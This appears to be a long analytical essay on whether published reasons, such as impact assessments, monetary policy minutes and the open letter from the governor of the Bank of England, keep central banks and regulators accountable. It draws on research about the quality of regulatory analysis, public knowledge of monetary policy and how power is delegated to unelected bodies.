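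The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has pointed out that OIRA both ensures that agencies base their rules on analysis and controls the agencies for the president. OIRA is therefore not neutral, and a president who wants a rule quickly may not want it to find flaws in the rule. In January 2025, Trump also ordered agencies to name ten existing rules for repeal for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. Benefits do not count towards that offset, so the filter rule would count as a $400 million cost however many deaths it prevented.

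### The British and European reviewers

The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews impact assessments, consists of eight independent experts, according to its *Membership* page. The committee can only advise, and ministers may go ahead with a proposal even if the committee has rated its assessment "not fit for purpose". It gives this red rating if a department has not adequately shown why the government should act, what the options are, or why it prefers one of them. The committee comments on the evidence and takes no view on whether the policy is good.

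The committee's powers over the figures have weakened. Until September 2023, it could give an assessment a red rating for a poor estimate of the direct costs to business. It now grades the "scorecard" of a rule's impacts separately, and a poor grade does not affect the overall rating, so an assessment can be rated green even if the committee thinks its scorecard gives ministers inadequate support for a decision.

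The government has also considered getting rid of the committee. A Treasury official told lawmakers in March that ministers were reviewing whether the committee had slowed reforms (Figueiredo's *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision* (2026)). The Royal Statistical Society objected that abolition would save only about £500,000 a year. The committee was still publishing in late November. By then the government had revived the Better Regulation Executive to help cut the administrative burden of regulation on business by 25%. The Treasury thinks this cut would save £5.6 billion a year (Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026)).

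The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board is part of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. Its opinion on an impact assessment can be positive, positive with reservations or negative. After a negative opinion, officials must revise the assessment before they formally consult other Commission departments. In December 2025 the board's *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act* gave a negative opinion on plans for a new telecoms law, partly because the assessment had not analysed its four problems uniformly. The Commission still proposed the law the following month. The board can evidently force officials to rewrite an assessment, but a few weeks leave them little time to rethink the policy.

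### How good the analysis is

Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, surveyed the research on whether economic analysis leads to better rules. They found that analyses in the United States and the EU often fell short of widely accepted guidelines, and that the link between analysis and decisions was "tenuous". They saw no strong evidence that economic analysis had generally made a significant difference, but thought even small improvements were worth having when rules cost billions.

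Researchers cannot observe the rules that agencies would have issued without the requirement to write impact statements. If officials drop a bad idea because they know the figures will look terrible, they publish no analysis of it, and nobody can count that as a success for the requirement. The survey is therefore better evidence that many analyses are poor than that requiring them achieves nothing.

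Later researchers graded the documents more systematically. For *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, a nine-member team scored the analyses of economically significant rules that US agencies proposed that year. They gave marks from 0 to 5 on criteria drawn from Executive Order 12866 and White House guidance. Earlier studies had concentrated on health, safety and environmental rules, but this one also covered economic rules, civil rights rules and rules that transfer money. Average quality was not high, but somewhat better than earlier scorecards had suggested.

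Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall's *Continuity, change, and priorities* (2013) compared the regulatory analysis for rules proposed from 2008 to 2010, under Presidents Bush and Obama. It found that the quality of the analysis was generally low but varied widely, and was much lower for rules about how the government spends or collects money. Their summary in The Regulatory Review, *Does the president's political party lead to better or worse RIAs?*, suggested that an agency whose usual aims match the president's may not need to work as hard on its analysis to get a rule past OIRA.

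Haste seems to make the analysis worse. Ellig and Conover (2014), in *Presidential priorities, congressional control, and the quality of regulatory analysis*, used similar scores to study healthcare and homeland security rules. They concluded that presidential directives and congressional deadlines leave agencies less able and less inclined to produce good analysis. The problem was visible in interim final rules. The public may therefore get the poorest explanations for the rules a president cares about most.

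These scores measure the quality of the documents, which may not match the quality of the decisions they explain. The researchers also tried to judge whether agencies had used the analysis, but they could only look for evidence in what the agencies published. An official who had already settled on a rule could easily cite the analysis as a reason for it.

### How accurate the forecasts are

An impact statement contains forecasts, so outsiders can check it against what happened, as they can with forward guidance. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), compared predicted and actual costs for 25 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. Predicted total costs were too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

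In many cases, total costs were lower than predicted because the rule reduced pollution by less than predicted. The lower totals therefore only partly support the claim, often made by people who favour regulation, that rules turn out to be cheaper than governments and companies fear. For rules from the EPA and the US workplace safety agency, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution control were too low about as often as they were too high. They were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Companies also found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

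The filter example shows why the cause of the error matters. If only three-quarters of the factories fit filters, the cost falls from $400 million to $300 million, but deaths prevented also fall from 40 to 30, so the net benefit drops from $120 million to $90 million. If all the factories comply and filters are a quarter cheaper than expected, the net benefit rises to $220 million. An outsider who checked only the total cost would find the same $100 million overestimate in both cases.

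Forecasts of benefits have not been very reliable either. The Cato Institute summarised case studies by Resources for the Future, an environmental research group, that covered 22 benefit estimates. Ten were too high by 25% or more, six were fairly accurate and six were too low. Both samples are small and include only rules for which somebody later collected data, so the proportions may not hold for regulation as a whole.

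Governments could check many more of their forecasts than they do, and a department that never checks a forecast does not have to explain why it was wrong. British law requires departments to review many regulations within five years, but 40 of these reviews were overdue in November 2026, down from 47 in May (Gibson, 2026, *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*). Stephen Gibson, who chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, complained that departments had broken repeated promises to catch up.

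### Analysis written after the choice

Critics often object that officials choose a policy first and produce the analysis afterwards to justify it. The dates sometimes show that the analysis came second. Faced with a real emergency, Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day in April 2025 so that the government could keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025) records that the department published its impact assessment on 22 January 2026, nine months too late to help MPs decide how to vote.

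Writing the analysis late probably harms the comparison of alternatives most. Once a minister has announced a policy, officials have good reason to estimate its costs carefully, because they will have to carry it out, but little reason to work out the best version of an option the minister has rejected. The statement may then compare the minister's plan only with doing nothing and an obviously bad option.

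Defenders of impact statements can reply that outside review may still expose a weak case. The figures in the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) support them up to a point. The committee had examined 122 assessments under the system introduced in 2023:

- 70% received a green rating when departments first submitted them;
- 28% went back to the department with an initial notice of the committee's concerns;
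- 95% were green by the end of the process, and six assessments received a final red rating.

The Home Office and the housing ministry did worst, with 50% and 60% of their first submissions not fit for purpose. The committee was often concerned about the reasons for acting and the choice of options, which are the parts most likely to suffer when a department has already decided what to do.

The improvement from 70% to 95% shows that departments respond to criticism, but not that any of them changed its policy. A department can satisfy the committee by explaining more convincingly why it rejected an alternative. Researchers would have to compare the preferred option before and after the committee objected to find out how often review changes the choice, and the ratings do not record that.

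The committee can still publicly criticise a department whose figures are impressive. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* on the Future Buildings Standard, a set of energy rules for new non-residential buildings, was red even though the department estimated a net benefit to society of £874 million. The committee accepted that the department had assessed its preferred option rigorously, but found that it had not adequately compared other workable packages of measures or considered exempting small firms. An MP who read only the headline figure would miss these gaps, and the opinion gives her a specific question to put to the minister.

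British review does not force the minister to give a good answer, so it is better at exposing weak proposals than at stopping them. The think tank Re:State wants a watchdog with a broader remit and stronger powers, according to Civil Service World's *Regulation ‘too often the default response’ to policy problems, report warns*. OIRA can hold up a rule, but it acts for the president, who may have wanted the rule. Courts can sometimes go further. Ellig (2019), in *Better economic analysis can reduce regulators’ litigation risk*, drew on appeals court decisions and interviews with officials, and found that the quality of the economic analysis matters in court when an agency claims to have relied on it.

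### Proposals without an assessment

Reviewers can do little if the government writes no assessment. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed "Omnibus I", the first of ten packages that year meant to simplify EU law. It would relax two laws that make large companies report on their social and environmental effects and look for abuses in their supply chains. The Commission considered the proposal urgent and presented it without an impact assessment. Campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman also received complaints about other urgent proposals on farming and migration.

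The Ombudsman found maladministration, and the European Commission changed its procedures in April 2026. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Commission promises that more proposals will have an impact assessment and that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will examine more of them. But the board will give formal opinions, including negative ones, only on major proposals. It will issue recommendations on urgent or more limited ones.

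If a matter is too urgent even for that, the commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive the usual steps. Officials must then publish a shorter analysis within three months of the proposal. It must cover the problem, the chosen approach and the main costs and benefits, but it does not have to compare alternatives. The factors the Commission considers in judging urgency include "political context creating a need for urgent action", which a commissioner could probably find for most proposals that governments care about.

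In *By invitation only*, a report for the campaign group Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) criticise the Commission for leaving these exemptions to one commissioner's discretion. They fear that the approach behind Omnibus I, which they say gave large companies too much influence, will become standard practice. The day after the reform, Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, similarly argued that the reform legitimises the Commission's habit of cutting assessments short. The Commission can answer that a late analysis is better than none, and that it now has to record its reasons for claiming urgency, which is a modest improvement on 2025.

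Simplification needs an assessment as much as new regulation does. The Commission expects its ten packages and related proposals to save businesses and public administrations at least €15 billion a year. Like the filter rule's $400 million, this figure doesn't cover both costs and benefits. Readers also need to know what the old rules achieved and how much of that the EU would lose by relaxing them.

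Even a full assessment covers only what the Commission proposed. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, often rewrite a proposal before it becomes law. They have promised to assess their own substantial changes when they think it appropriate and necessary. The Commission reports that the Parliament used to do some of these assessments but no longer does, and that the Council has never done one.

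## Public understanding and the experts who read on the public's behalf

Few people outside government and business read an impact assessment or the minutes of an interest rate meeting. Those who cite central banks and agencies as precedents accept this, but claim that published reasons have kept these institutions answerable anyway. If they are right, somebody must have been checking those reasons on the public's behalf.

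### How little the public knows

Most of the research concerns central banks, which care what people believe because expectations of inflation affect wages and prices. *Central Bank Communication with the General Public* (Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this work and found that public knowledge of monetary policy was patchy at best. In 2009, researchers asked Dutch households whether each of eleven statements about the ECB's main objective was true. On average, people judged fewer than five correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. In Germany, only 6% of respondents could answer three simple multiple-choice questions about the ECB.

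Americans do not know much more about the Fed. Ipsos' *Few Americans understand the Federal Reserve’s role outside curbing inflation* (2022) reported that 21% of adults said they knew nothing about its responsibilities. US households also tend to think higher interest rates raise inflation, the opposite of what the FOMC intends. One explanation Blinder and colleagues cite is that people regard both as bad and assume bad things go together.

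Much of this ignorance is reasonable. While inflation stays low, a household gains little from following monetary policy. The share of British households with "no idea" what inflation would be in a year rose from about 10% in the early 2000s to nearly 20% by 2019. When prices began to climb in 2021, Google searches for "inflation" jumped in Germany, Canada and the United States. People notice when a policy hurts them, as Australian borrowers did in 2022, but by then the central bank has already made the mistake.

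The public is much less likely to notice a change in the reasoning behind policy. The Fed's 2020 decision to let inflation run moderately above 2% for a while was one of its biggest changes in years, and the press covered it widely. For *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues surveyed US households every day around the announcement. Slightly more people than usual said they had heard news about monetary policy, but those who had were no more likely than others to identify the new strategy correctly.

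Most people hear about central banks from television and newspapers, and very few read what the banks publish. Journalists therefore select what reaches them. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) describes how journalists combine a central bank's statements with other economic news and their own editorial choices.

### Whether plainer writing helps

In November 2017 the Bank of England began adding simpler summaries to its quarterly Inflation Report, while keeping the technical version for specialists. Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist, and McMahon studied the change in *Central Bank Communications and the General Public* (2018). Visits to the Bank's website rose substantially, mostly to the new material, and readers understood it better. Haldane and McMahon wanted more research but thought there were compelling reasons to keep trying to reach the public.

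*Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights* (Bholat, Broughton and colleagues, 2018) tested the new summary on a representative sample of the UK population. People who saw it understood the main messages better than those who saw the traditional executive summary. They did better still when the text related those messages to their own lives, for example by explaining the fall in the pound after the Brexit vote through the cost of holidays abroad. The simpler language seems to have helped more than the pictures.

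For the largest experiment, reported in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022) surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans in 2018. Asked what inflation rate the Fed was aiming for, fewer than 20% correctly said 2%, and almost 40% said 10% or more. The researchers then randomly divided respondents into nine groups. Eight each read a different piece of information, and the ninth read nothing. Everyone forecast inflation for the next year before and after this step, and many did so again three and six months later.

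The table gives the average change in four groups' forecasts, in percentage points, compared with the group that read nothing:

| What people read | Immediately | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed's 2% inflation target | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| The FOMC's full statement | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| A USA Today article on the same meeting | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| US population growth of 2% over three years | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

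Coibion and colleagues included population growth, which has nothing to do with next year's inflation, to see whether any mention of 2% would pull people's answers towards that figure. It did, slightly. The newspaper article had only about twice that effect, although it was much easier to read than the FOMC's statement. Coibion and colleagues think people discounted the article because they distrust newspapers. People with less education and lower incomes discounted it most.

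The full statement did hardly any better than a single sentence giving the target, so readers may have picked out the number and ignored the reasons around it. The number is useful, because someone who knows that the Fed aims for 2% inflation can tell that 8% is a failure. But nothing in the results suggests that people could have judged the quality of the FOMC's argument. The effects had also disappeared after six months.

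Teaching people in person works better, at least for a short time. *ECB visitors* (Jung, Mongelli and Scherf, 2025) reports a field experiment with 5,000 people who visited the ECB in Frankfurt between December 2022 and May 2025. Some groups heard an hour's lecture on monetary policy before giving their inflation forecasts, and others gave their forecasts first. The share who expected inflation in line with the ECB's 2% target was 15 percentage points higher among those who heard the lecture first. Among visitors who knew least beforehand, the difference was over 40 points.

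These visitors were volunteers, they answered straight after the lecture, and ECB staff both taught them and helped write the study. About 20,000 people visit the ECB each year, roughly one in 17,000 people in the euro area. Jung and Mongelli, in *What happens when central banks communicate with non experts*, also suggest that visitors with no prior knowledge changed their forecasts because they trusted the speaker. Such trust helps the ECB control inflation, but a visitor who accepts the ECB's forecast on trust is no better able to question it.

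### Understanding by proxy

A citizen who can't follow the reasons for a decision understands it by proxy if capable readers with differing interests can follow them and will object publicly when they are bad. She needs to know only whether anyone has objected and whether somebody in authority has dealt with the objection.

The image of an alarm comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. They argued that Congress oversaw agencies mostly through "fire alarms", giving citizens and interest groups the right to see what agencies were doing, to object, and to seek help from courts or Congress. They said that scholars who accused Congress of neglecting oversight, because it held few systematic investigations, were looking for "police patrols", in which legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work themselves. Legislators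 prefer fire alarms because others do most of the searching, and because the complaints come from people who may reward them for helping.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argued that citizens should choose society's aims and leave experts to work out the means, but that citizens then need some assurance that the experts are pursuing those aims. *The Limits of Transparency* (Heldt and Herzog, 2021) summarises the mechanisms he proposed in a 2012 chapter. One is "overlapping understanding", a chain of people who each understand the one before. An economist at an investment bank can follow the MPC's minutes, a financial journalist can follow the economist, and a borrower can follow the journalist. Another is solidarity with like-minded experts, as when a trade union member trusts the union's economist. Christiano also relied on competition between political parties to expose false claims to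 expertise, and on sanctions for experts who abuse their position.

Together, these accounts imply that understanding by proxy depends on five conditions:

- the readers are competent enough to find a mistake in the reasons;
- they are independent, so they have little to lose by annoying the body they check;
- they are rivals, so one reader has a motive to expose what another would rather ignore;
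- they have access to the reasons and the evidence in time to use them;
- they have a usable remedy, meaning that someone with power over the decision has to respond.

State Farm's lawsuit over seatbelts met all five conditions. The insurer could afford statisticians and lawyers, and it did not depend on the safety agency. It gained from fewer injuries, which put it at odds with carmakers, who benefited from cheaper cars. It could read the agency's record, so motorists did not have to, and the Supreme Court could send the decision back to the agency.

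Citizens can learn something about an agency's decision from the fact that no expert reader has complained about it. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions and 100 of them rest on bad reasoning. Someone who can't follow any of them should put the chance that a particular decision is flawed at 10%. Now suppose a capable reader checks them all and complains about 80 of the flawed decisions and none of the sound ones. That leaves 920 decisions without a complaint, of which 20 are flawed. Without reading any of them, the citizen can now put the chance that an unchallenged decision is flawed at about 2%.

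A second reader who catches 80% of the remaining flaws would lower the chance that a decision nobody complained about is flawed to about 0.4%. But if the second reader learned the same methods as the first and misses the same 20 flawed decisions, the chance stays at 2%. If nobody was reading, the lack of complaints is not evidence that a decision is sound, and the chance is still 10%.

In practice, readers also complain about sound decisions when it suits them, so someone has to investigate their complaints. For central banks, a parliamentary committee often does this.

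### What members of parliament can check

Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey's *Deliberative Accountability in Parliamentary Committees* (2022) examines this kind of questioning in hearings on monetary policy, financial stability, and tax and spending in both houses of the UK Parliament between 2010 and 2015. It draws on transcripts, video recordings and interviews. Broadly, she found that hearings with central bankers were less partisan than those with ministers, and closer to a reasoned exchange. Readers should know that she is married to Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, though this does not discredit her findings.

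A reasoned exchange is a good sign, because members of parliament who only wanted to score points would learn little from the answers. But it does not show that members caught mistakes, and politeness towards an expert may simply be deference.

MPs can do a fair amount of scrutiny without technical knowledge. In 2014, for example, Pat McFadden noticed that Mark Carney's hints about interest rates had changed within two weeks. Anyone who keeps a record can ask why this month's reason differs from last month's. MPs find it much harder to tell when a consistent reason is wrong, and the Treasury Committee depends on its staff, its advisers and outside economists for that.

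The European Parliament is in a weaker position. Heldt and Herzog argue that its members have little incentive to scrutinise the ECB because they can't impose sanctions on it. National parliaments have even less power over the ECB. After a 2014 European Parliament report on how the bodies running the euro area's rescue programmes dealt with national parliaments, the ECB said it was "not accountable to national parliaments".

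Heldt and Herzog may underestimate how much legislators can achieve by asking embarrassing questions without a formal sanction, since the Treasury Committee can't punish the MPC either. But Parliament can change the law that gives the Bank its powers, while the ECB's independence is set out in a treaty that can be amended only if all member states agree.

In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court demanded that the ECB explain why the economic side effects of its bond purchases were proportionate to its aim of stable prices. The ECB had to set out reasons that it had not previously given in a form the court would accept, and the German parliament was satisfied with them. Critics thought the court had exceeded its powers, but the court, which could order a remedy, had obtained an answer.

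### What investors read for

Investors in financial markets are a central bank's most attentive readers. They react so fast that researchers can measure the effect of a single announcement within minutes. These investors are competent and numerous, and they compete with each other. They also seem independent, since most of them can sell a bond without asking the central bank for anything.

Investors want to know what bonds will be worth, which is different from wanting good policy. An investor who sees that a central bank is about to make a mistake can bet on the consequences without telling anyone. A large enough bet may move prices, and others may notice. But a fall in bond prices shows only that investors expect higher interest rates or more risk, not whether they think the decision was wrong or unjust to renters.

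Investors can also repeat a central bank's views back to it, as Warsh complained when he argued against forward guidance. Blinder and colleagues call this an echo chamber. An investor who uses the central bank's forecast in her own model cannot independently check that forecast.

Economists at commercial banks explain policy to journalists and clients, which helps the wider public. Heldt and Herzog warn that these economists may be serving their own agendas or their employers'. A household can still learn from these economists if they disagree with each other, or if one says something awkward for her own employer.

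### Experts who think alike

Expert readers are useful to the public only if they notice things the central bank has missed. Heldt and Herzog doubt that enough of them are independent of the ECB. The people who understand central banks best tend to be macroeconomists who studied in the same departments as central bankers. They may need the bank's data, work with its staff or hope for a job there. Peter Dietsch and colleagues found that on average 39% of articles in macroeconomics journals between 2006 and 2015 had at least one author from a central bank.

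The Fed has similar ties to the banks it supervises. Each regional Reserve Bank has nine directors, three of whom are supposed to represent the public interest. At the time of the 2008 crisis, one of these public-interest directors chaired the board of the New York Fed while sitting on the board of Goldman Sachs. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary quoted in *Financial Citizenship* (Riles, 2018), accepted much of the criticism of such ties. He called the director's dual role "indefensible", but he also thought that excluding people from finance would deprive the Fed of expertise.

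Economists with shared training still disagree. Catherine Mann and Alan Taylor drew different conclusions from the same data in November 2026. Summers warned in early 2021 that American inflation could rise sharply, a year before the Fed raised rates. The Fed was slow to act even though an insider had warned of the risk, so the problem was not a lack of competent critics.

The greater danger is that everyone with the relevant training overlooks the same thing. Before 2008, central banks and academic economists used standard models that largely left out the banking system. An outside economist could have checked a central bank's reasoning line by line with the same kind of model and found nothing wrong.

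Outsiders face the opposite difficulty, because they may be distant enough to judge fairly but often know too little to judge well. Heldt and Herzog think this can be overcome, since specialised journalists can learn enough of a field's language to question its experts without being able to do the experts' work. They also suggest economists from other subfields, political scientists and sociologists for this role. Such people would probably miss some technical errors that a macroeconomist would find, but they would not all miss the same ones.

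The people usually treated as the Fed's expert readers come from a narrower circle. For *Federal Reserve Communications* (2026), Ahmad and Wessel sent a survey to 291 "Fed watchers" in the spring, before Warsh took over as chair. Of the 52 who replied, 32 worked at universities or think tanks and 20 in the private sector. The survey had no separate category for trade unions or groups that represent tenants or borrowers. The median respondent gave the Fed's communications a B+ (Brookings, *Grading Fed communications*, 2026). That is a good mark from people who read them for a living, but it is little evidence of whether anyone was reading on behalf of the households in the other surveys.

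### Groups without a reader

Somebody must also find it worthwhile to raise the alarm. Suppose one rule costs a single company £5 million, and another costs ten million tenants £5 each. The second rule does ten times as much harm in total, but no tenant would spend even an hour on it, while the company would pay a lawyer £100,000 to fight the first. The tenants could raise the same sum for a penny each if they organised, but few would go to the trouble when they could leave it to others.

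The research on notice and comment found that businesses comment more and win more changes. One reason is that they can better afford to monitor agencies and object to their decisions. A legislature that relies on outsiders to report problems will therefore hear mostly from those with the money to do so. If only industry complains, legislators may conclude that the agency is serving the public well.

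People without an organisation to represent them are often those who know least about the policy. Blinder and colleagues collected 13 sets of statistical results on who understands monetary policy. More educated people knew more in 85% of them, and people with higher incomes knew more in 69%. People with little money and little schooling are therefore less likely to realise that a decision affects them, and may not know whom to ask for help.

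### Wider participation or better proxies

Riles, an anthropologist and legal scholar, thinks that central banks cannot solve the problem of public understanding by explaining themselves better to the same experts. Under the usual bargain, the public gives up control over monetary policy and receives expertise and transparency in return. This bargain depends on the belief that central bankers are technicians who stand apart from politics. But they negotiate with finance ministries, and in 2008 they helped decide which firms to rescue. People who discover this feel deceived, and politicians can exploit their anger. Riles cites the bipartisan campaign to "Audit the Fed" as an example.

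She argues for "financial citizenship", in which citizens and politicians learn enough about economic policy to join debates over it, and central bankers treat them as participants. Central banks have made a modest start with public listening events. After the Fed held a series of them in 2019, Jerome Powell said that people from poorer communities had made clear how much a strong job market mattered to them. What they said influenced the strategy the Fed adopted in 2020.

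In this example, ordinary people knew more than the Fed's economists about what it was like to find work after years without it, which was relevant to how the Fed weighed unemployment against inflation. But they could not check the Fed's inflation forecast, which turned out to be the bigger problem. Participation seems better suited to arguments about aims and harms than to checking technical reasons. It also takes time, so the people who attend may be no more typical of the public than those who write to agencies about proposed rules.

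Heldt and Herzog reply that citizens and politicians will still need help from experts who are independent of the central bank. They propose an independent advisory board for the ECB. Most of its members would be experts nominated by civil society organisations, including some from fields that monetary policy affects, such as consumer protection. Members would serve limited terms to reduce the risk that the ECB wins them over. The board could see information that would disturb markets if published, and could explain other matters to the public. Its powers might range from giving advice to vetoing some decisions.

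A board with a veto would be another unelected body with power over monetary policy, and citizens would need someone to check it too. An advisory board would avoid this problem, but the ECB could ignore it unless a parliament or court took up its complaints. Someone would also have to decide which organisations could nominate members, and that choice would largely determine whose questions the board asked.

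Many US states pay for a consumer advocate, who has a staff of lawyers and analysts and represents households when electricity and gas companies ask regulators for higher prices. The advocate can examine a company's figures, call expert witnesses and often appeal to a court. This gives households expert scrutiny they could not afford individually, though the same state that appoints the regulators usually sets the advocate's budget.

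## Mandates, removal and override as the force behind reasons

A consumer advocate can show that a price increase rests on bad figures, but only the regulator or a court can stop it. Similarly, central banks and agencies may have stayed answerable mainly because elected politicians wrote their mandates, appointed their leaders and could change the law. The published reasons may have added little.

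Some historical evidence supports this explanation. Until February 1994 the Fed did not announce its interest rate decisions on the day it made them, and it published much less of its thinking than it does now. Yet US inflation fell from over 13% in 1980 to 3% in 1993, while Congress had much the same powers over the Fed as it has today. Comparing institutions also supports the explanation. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee and the US Supreme Court have both found gaps in published reasons, but only the Court could force a response.

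Low inflation shows that the Fed did its job, but not that it was answerable for it. In the seatbelt case, the Court could act only because the agency had published its reasoning.

### Two imaginary central banks

Two hypothetical central banks each have a 2% inflation target. The first publishes every forecast and transcript and answers every question, but its governors serve for life and no law can change its target or its decisions. The second publishes only its interest rate, and parliament can dismiss its governor at any time, for any reason.

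Suppose the first bank decides to bring inflation down from 5% in one year instead of three, and publishes a forecast that the faster route will cost an extra 200,000 jobs. Members of parliament know exactly what they object to, and they may even persuade the governors. But if the governors listen and carry on, nobody can impose a consequence, so the bank is not accountable under Bovens's definition.

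Parliament has full power over the second bank but does not know when to use it. Suppose 100 countries have a bank like this, and that 80 of the governors are competent and 20 are poor. In a given year, 30% of the competent governors miss the target through bad luck and 60% of the poor ones miss it, which comes to 24 competent governors and 12 poor ones. A parliament that sees only the inflation rate cannot tell them apart, so if every parliament dismisses a governor who misses, they lose twice as many competent governors as poor ones.

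Now suppose the governors have to publish their reasons, and expert readers expose nine of the 12 poor governors but wrongly condemn three of the 24 competent ones:

| | Poor governors dismissed | Competent governors dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, but no power to dismiss | 0 | 0 |
| Power to dismiss, but no reasons | 12 | 24 |
| Both | 9 | 3 |

In this example, published reasons let three poor governors avoid dismissal, but they make decisions about whom to dismiss far more accurate. The numbers are invented, and the advantage would shrink if readers were worse at judging the reasons.

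The table omits another defect of the second bank. A governor whom parliament can dismiss without explanation has an incentive to please it, for instance with cheap credit before an election. That brings back the inflationary bias that delegation was meant to cure. Voters could not tell whether parliament had dismissed her for failing at her job or for refusing such favours.

The premise that published reasons did much to hold central banks and expert agencies to account therefore needs a condition, because reasons can do a good deal only when somebody has the power to act on them.

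### Tucker's conditions for delegating power

Paul Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018) tries to settle how much power a legislature may hand over and what it must keep. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his principles. He would let a legislature insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only after wide public debate, and only if seven conditions hold:

- the legislature can specify the goal;
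- society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
- politicians would have trouble committing themselves to a settled policy;
- the agency's tools are likely to work, and there are outside experts in the field;
- the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or shift political power;
- the legislature can oversee both the agency's performance and whether the whole arrangement is working;
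- society can give officials the kind of prestige that binds them to the goal.

Tucker relies on officials' concern for their reputations to discipline them, as elections discipline politicians, and he argued in The Regulatory Review that this cannot work if people do not know what the officials have committed to. A central bank told to keep inflation at 2% has clearly missed its target when inflation is 5%, but one told to "promote a healthy economy" could defend the same 5% by pointing to jobs or exports. Tucker therefore wants an objective that outsiders can monitor, and if there are several objectives, he wants the law to rank them.

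The condition on values leaves the largest choices to politicians. An agency may decide how to reach a goal but not, for example, how much wealth to move from savers to borrowers. Tucker concedes that no neat line separates politics from administration, and thinks the boundary can be settled only through politics.

He also has rules about the powers that politicians keep. Any power to override an agency should be explicit in law, and politicians should have to tell the legislature and the public when they use it. No single politician should be able to fill a committee with allies. In an emergency, the agency should try to consult elected representatives before taking measures they did not foresee when they granted its powers.

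Published reasons have an important but limited role in Tucker's scheme. They help the legislature check whether officials have kept to the goal it chose, but most of the legitimacy comes from the legislature having chosen that goal.

### Choices that a mandate leaves open

Mandates may settle much less than this scheme requires. In *Central Banks*, Jens van 't Klooster (2025) divides carrying out a mandate into four steps and finds important choices at each. The bank turns a general aim into measurable objectives, picks a strategy and tools, sets the interest rate, and decides which assets to trade. US law directs the Fed to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but does not specify what to do when these conflict. The Fed chose its own 2% inflation target. The ECB may lend against "adequate" collateral, and it decides what is adequate.

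Setting the interest rate looks like the most technical step, and central bankers often defend it by citing the long-run neutrality of money, the theory that cheap credit brings no lasting gain in jobs. If that is right, there is no lasting trade-off between inflation and jobs. Van 't Klooster replies that when and how a bank lets the economy fall into recession can affect employment and wages for a long time. A worker who loses her job at 58 may never find another, even if overall employment recovers.

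The choice of tools also creates winners and losers. After the 2008 crisis the Bank of England created money to buy bonds, which pushed up asset prices. A study by Bank economists estimated that this raised average wealth by £3,000 for the poorest tenth of households and £350,000 for the richest tenth. The Bank can reply that the study found broadly similar percentage gains, and that the rich gained more in pounds because they had far more to begin with. But whether to compare pounds or percentages is a question of fairness, which the Bank cannot settle by explaining its policy more clearly.

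Van 't Klooster thinks the decisive point is that democratic politics should determine how much discretion a central bank has. He does not conclude that politicians should set interest rates, because legislators cannot foresee every choice and may reasonably judge that officials with more time and expertise will decide some matters better. On this view, a central bank may make contested choices if the legislature has knowingly let it, but nobody should pretend that those choices are technical.

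The political theorist Leah Downey argues in *Our Money* (2025) and earlier work that elected representatives have to keep returning to a policy they have delegated and remain able to change it, rather than grant the power only once. A legislature that leaves monetary policy to experts for 40 years still has the legal right to take it back, but it may no longer know how. Heavy dependence on AI could have the same effect. Explanations do not solve this problem if the people who receive them can no longer choose anything else.

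One objection is that frequent political votes would bring back the temptation that delegation was meant to remove. If firms expected a new inflation target after every election, the target would do little to restrain their prices. This is a good argument against letting parliament vote on each interest rate decision, but a weaker one against scheduled reviews of the target and the tools. Canada's government and central bank have renewed their inflation agreement about every five years, and the target has stayed at 2% since the mid-1990s. But the agreement is between ministers and officials, so legislators have less of a role than Downey wants.

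### The governor's open letter

The UK government both sets the Bank of England's inflation target and requires the Bank to explain when inflation strays too far from it. The Treasury has to restate the target at least once a year. According to van 't Klooster, no other major central bank receives its precise target from the finance ministry. The chancellor's instructions to the Monetary Policy Committee, called the remit, require the governor to write the chancellor an open letter if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target.

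A rate of 3.0% does not require a letter, but 3.1% does. In the letter the governor has to explain:

- why inflation has moved away from the target;
- what the committee is doing about it;
- how soon the committee expects inflation to return;
- how this approach fits the government's aims, including any cost to output and jobs.

If inflation is still outside the range three months later, the governor writes again. The chancellor publishes a reply.

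Mervyn King wrote the first letter in April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1%. Mark Carney had to write in February 2015 because inflation had fallen to 0.5%. Andrew Bailey wrote repeatedly during the surge in inflation after the pandemic, and inflation was again outside the range in September 2026, at 3.5%.

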